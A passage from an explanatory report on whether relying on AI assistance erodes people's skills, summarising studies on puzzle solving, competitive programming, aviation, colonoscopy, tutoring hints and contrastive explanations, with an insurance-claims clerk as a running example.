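| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| No AI offered | | 77% |

Neither group in the bottom two rows used AI, but people who had it and ignored it scored 12 points higher than people who never had it. The people who ignored it were probably better or more determined to begin with, even though all the groups did about equally well on the easy test beforehand. A similar difference, rather than the hints themselves, could explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers.

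Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the point deduction for using help rather than the form of the help. They had 124 people put six objects in order using five clues. In the middle phase, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged. Everyone then solved more puzzles without the AI.

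Between the first and last phases, people without AI sped up by 1.95 correct objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. This order fits the idea that easy help reduces learning, but even the largest gap, between no help and cheap help, could be due to chance. All three groups were equally accurate at the end.

Within the groups that had AI, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help tended to improve more. The number of times they asked made no clear difference. This suggests that a clerk could use AI often without losing much skill, as long as they try each claim alone first. The finding is again a correlation, and more able people may need help later.

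Wu and colleagues also cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues, which found that the effects of AI help depend on whether it prescribes moves or directs players' attention. This distinction is close to the one between a directive and a direction cue. An experiment with the board game Othello illustrates what directives can lead to. One player's only messages were "Where?!" and then "now?" four times. The assistant gave reasons for its moves, but as *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) notes, nothing in the exchange required the player to understand the board.

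### Evidence over several years

Skills take years to build and presumably a long time to lose, but few studies last that long. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this link did not appear among users who had qualified for elite contests. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, the top university contest, those whose practice had shifted more towards signs of AI use tended to perform better when working without AI.

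The researchers' explanation is that some people use AI to replace practice and others use it to practise better. Both groups can produce the same work with AI, but mainly the second group gets through contests that ban it. The records can't establish cause and effect. If the explanation is right, though, an employer who judges new engineers by work they did with AI might not be able to tell which of them can check that work.

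In a case closer to ordinary employment, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had relied for years on software to manage fixed assets. Their loss of skill became apparent only after the software was discontinued. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as evidence of deskilling. The case fits Bainbridge's argument well, but one workplace can't show how common the problem is.

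*Cognitive Debt*, a review of research on AI and thinking, describes a more hopeful example from the game of Go. After AI discovered new strategies, human players copied them and also explored moves that people had previously neglected. Unlike most clerks, Go players have strong reasons to study the AI's moves and must compete without it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only for small numbers of people. Records of AI use cover millions of people but mostly show what they produce with its help.

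### Regular work without AI

The obvious remedy is to have people do some of the work themselves. Aviation has the most experience with this. *Cognitive Debt* reports that automated flight can erode pilots' situational awareness as well as their manual skills. Bastani and colleagues note that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could fly safely when it failed. That advice was a precaution, and it doesn't show how much manual flying is enough.

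In the Polish study, nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period took place without AI, and the doctors still found fewer adenomas in them. If the tool caused the drop, regular work without it was not enough to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Working without AI also costs time. If a claim takes *k* times as long without AI, and an insurer reserves a share *s* of claims for such work, total working time rises by a fraction

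*s*(*k* − 1)

If clerks handle one claim in ten without AI and *k* = 3, they need 20% more time. The insurer can get more use out of that time by having the AI process the same claims out of the clerks' sight. Any disagreements then point to possible AI errors, as in independent aggregation. The insurer also learns how well its clerks work alone, which may not be clear from their normal work with AI. In the puzzle experiment, predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated their performance without it.

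Deciding claims from scratch may not give clerks enough practice at finding mistakes in a plausible recommendation. An engineer who writes one migration a month by hand may likewise get little practice at noticing what an agent has left out. Planting errors in the AI's work could give them that practice.

### Hints and explanations that contrast two answers

Giving hints before answers has the best experimental support, from the Turkish study, but is easier to do in a classroom than at work. GPT Tutor could give good hints because teachers had already written the solutions. A new insurance claim has no prewritten solution, and a hint from an AI that has misread the policy may lead the clerk to the same mistake. Hints also take longer; students spent 13% more time with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base.

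Hints therefore seem better suited to training on old cases whose answers are known. An insurer could give new clerks last year's disputed claims, with a tutor that has been given the outcomes. There is some reason to expect this to work, since Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* summarises four randomised trials of tutoring platforms and concludes that AI can help students learn.

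Buçinca and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require withholding the answer. They argue that people learn little from most AI explanations because these only justify the AI's choice, while someone who would have chosen differently wants to know why their own answer is worse. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting an insurance claim for water damage. An ordinary explanation might list all the evidence against the claim. A *contrastive explanation* might say that the damage looks like the result of a burst pipe, which the policy covers, but that the mould shows the leak was slow, and the policy doesn't cover slow leaks.

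To produce a contrastive explanation, the system predicts what a typical person would answer, identifies where this differs from the AI's choice, and has a language model describe the differences. In the experiment, 628 people chose suitable exercises for others under one of five conditions, including one without AI. People who received contrastive explanations improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were about as accurate.

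Having people answer first, so that the system could respond to their actual choice, did not significantly change how much they learned. People felt more competent and independent when the system predicted their answer than when they answered first. They seemed to learn less from contrasts with a random alternative than from contrasts with a likely one, but that difference could be due to chance.

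This suggests that recommendations don't necessarily stop people from learning, because the AI recommended an answer in both cases and only the explanation changed. But the experiment covered only short-term learning, and it measured how well people made decisions, not how well they caught the AI's errors. A contrastive explanation could make some errors harder to catch. If the clerk is right that a pipe burst and the AI is wrong, the clerk will read an argument against the belief that could have exposed the mistake.
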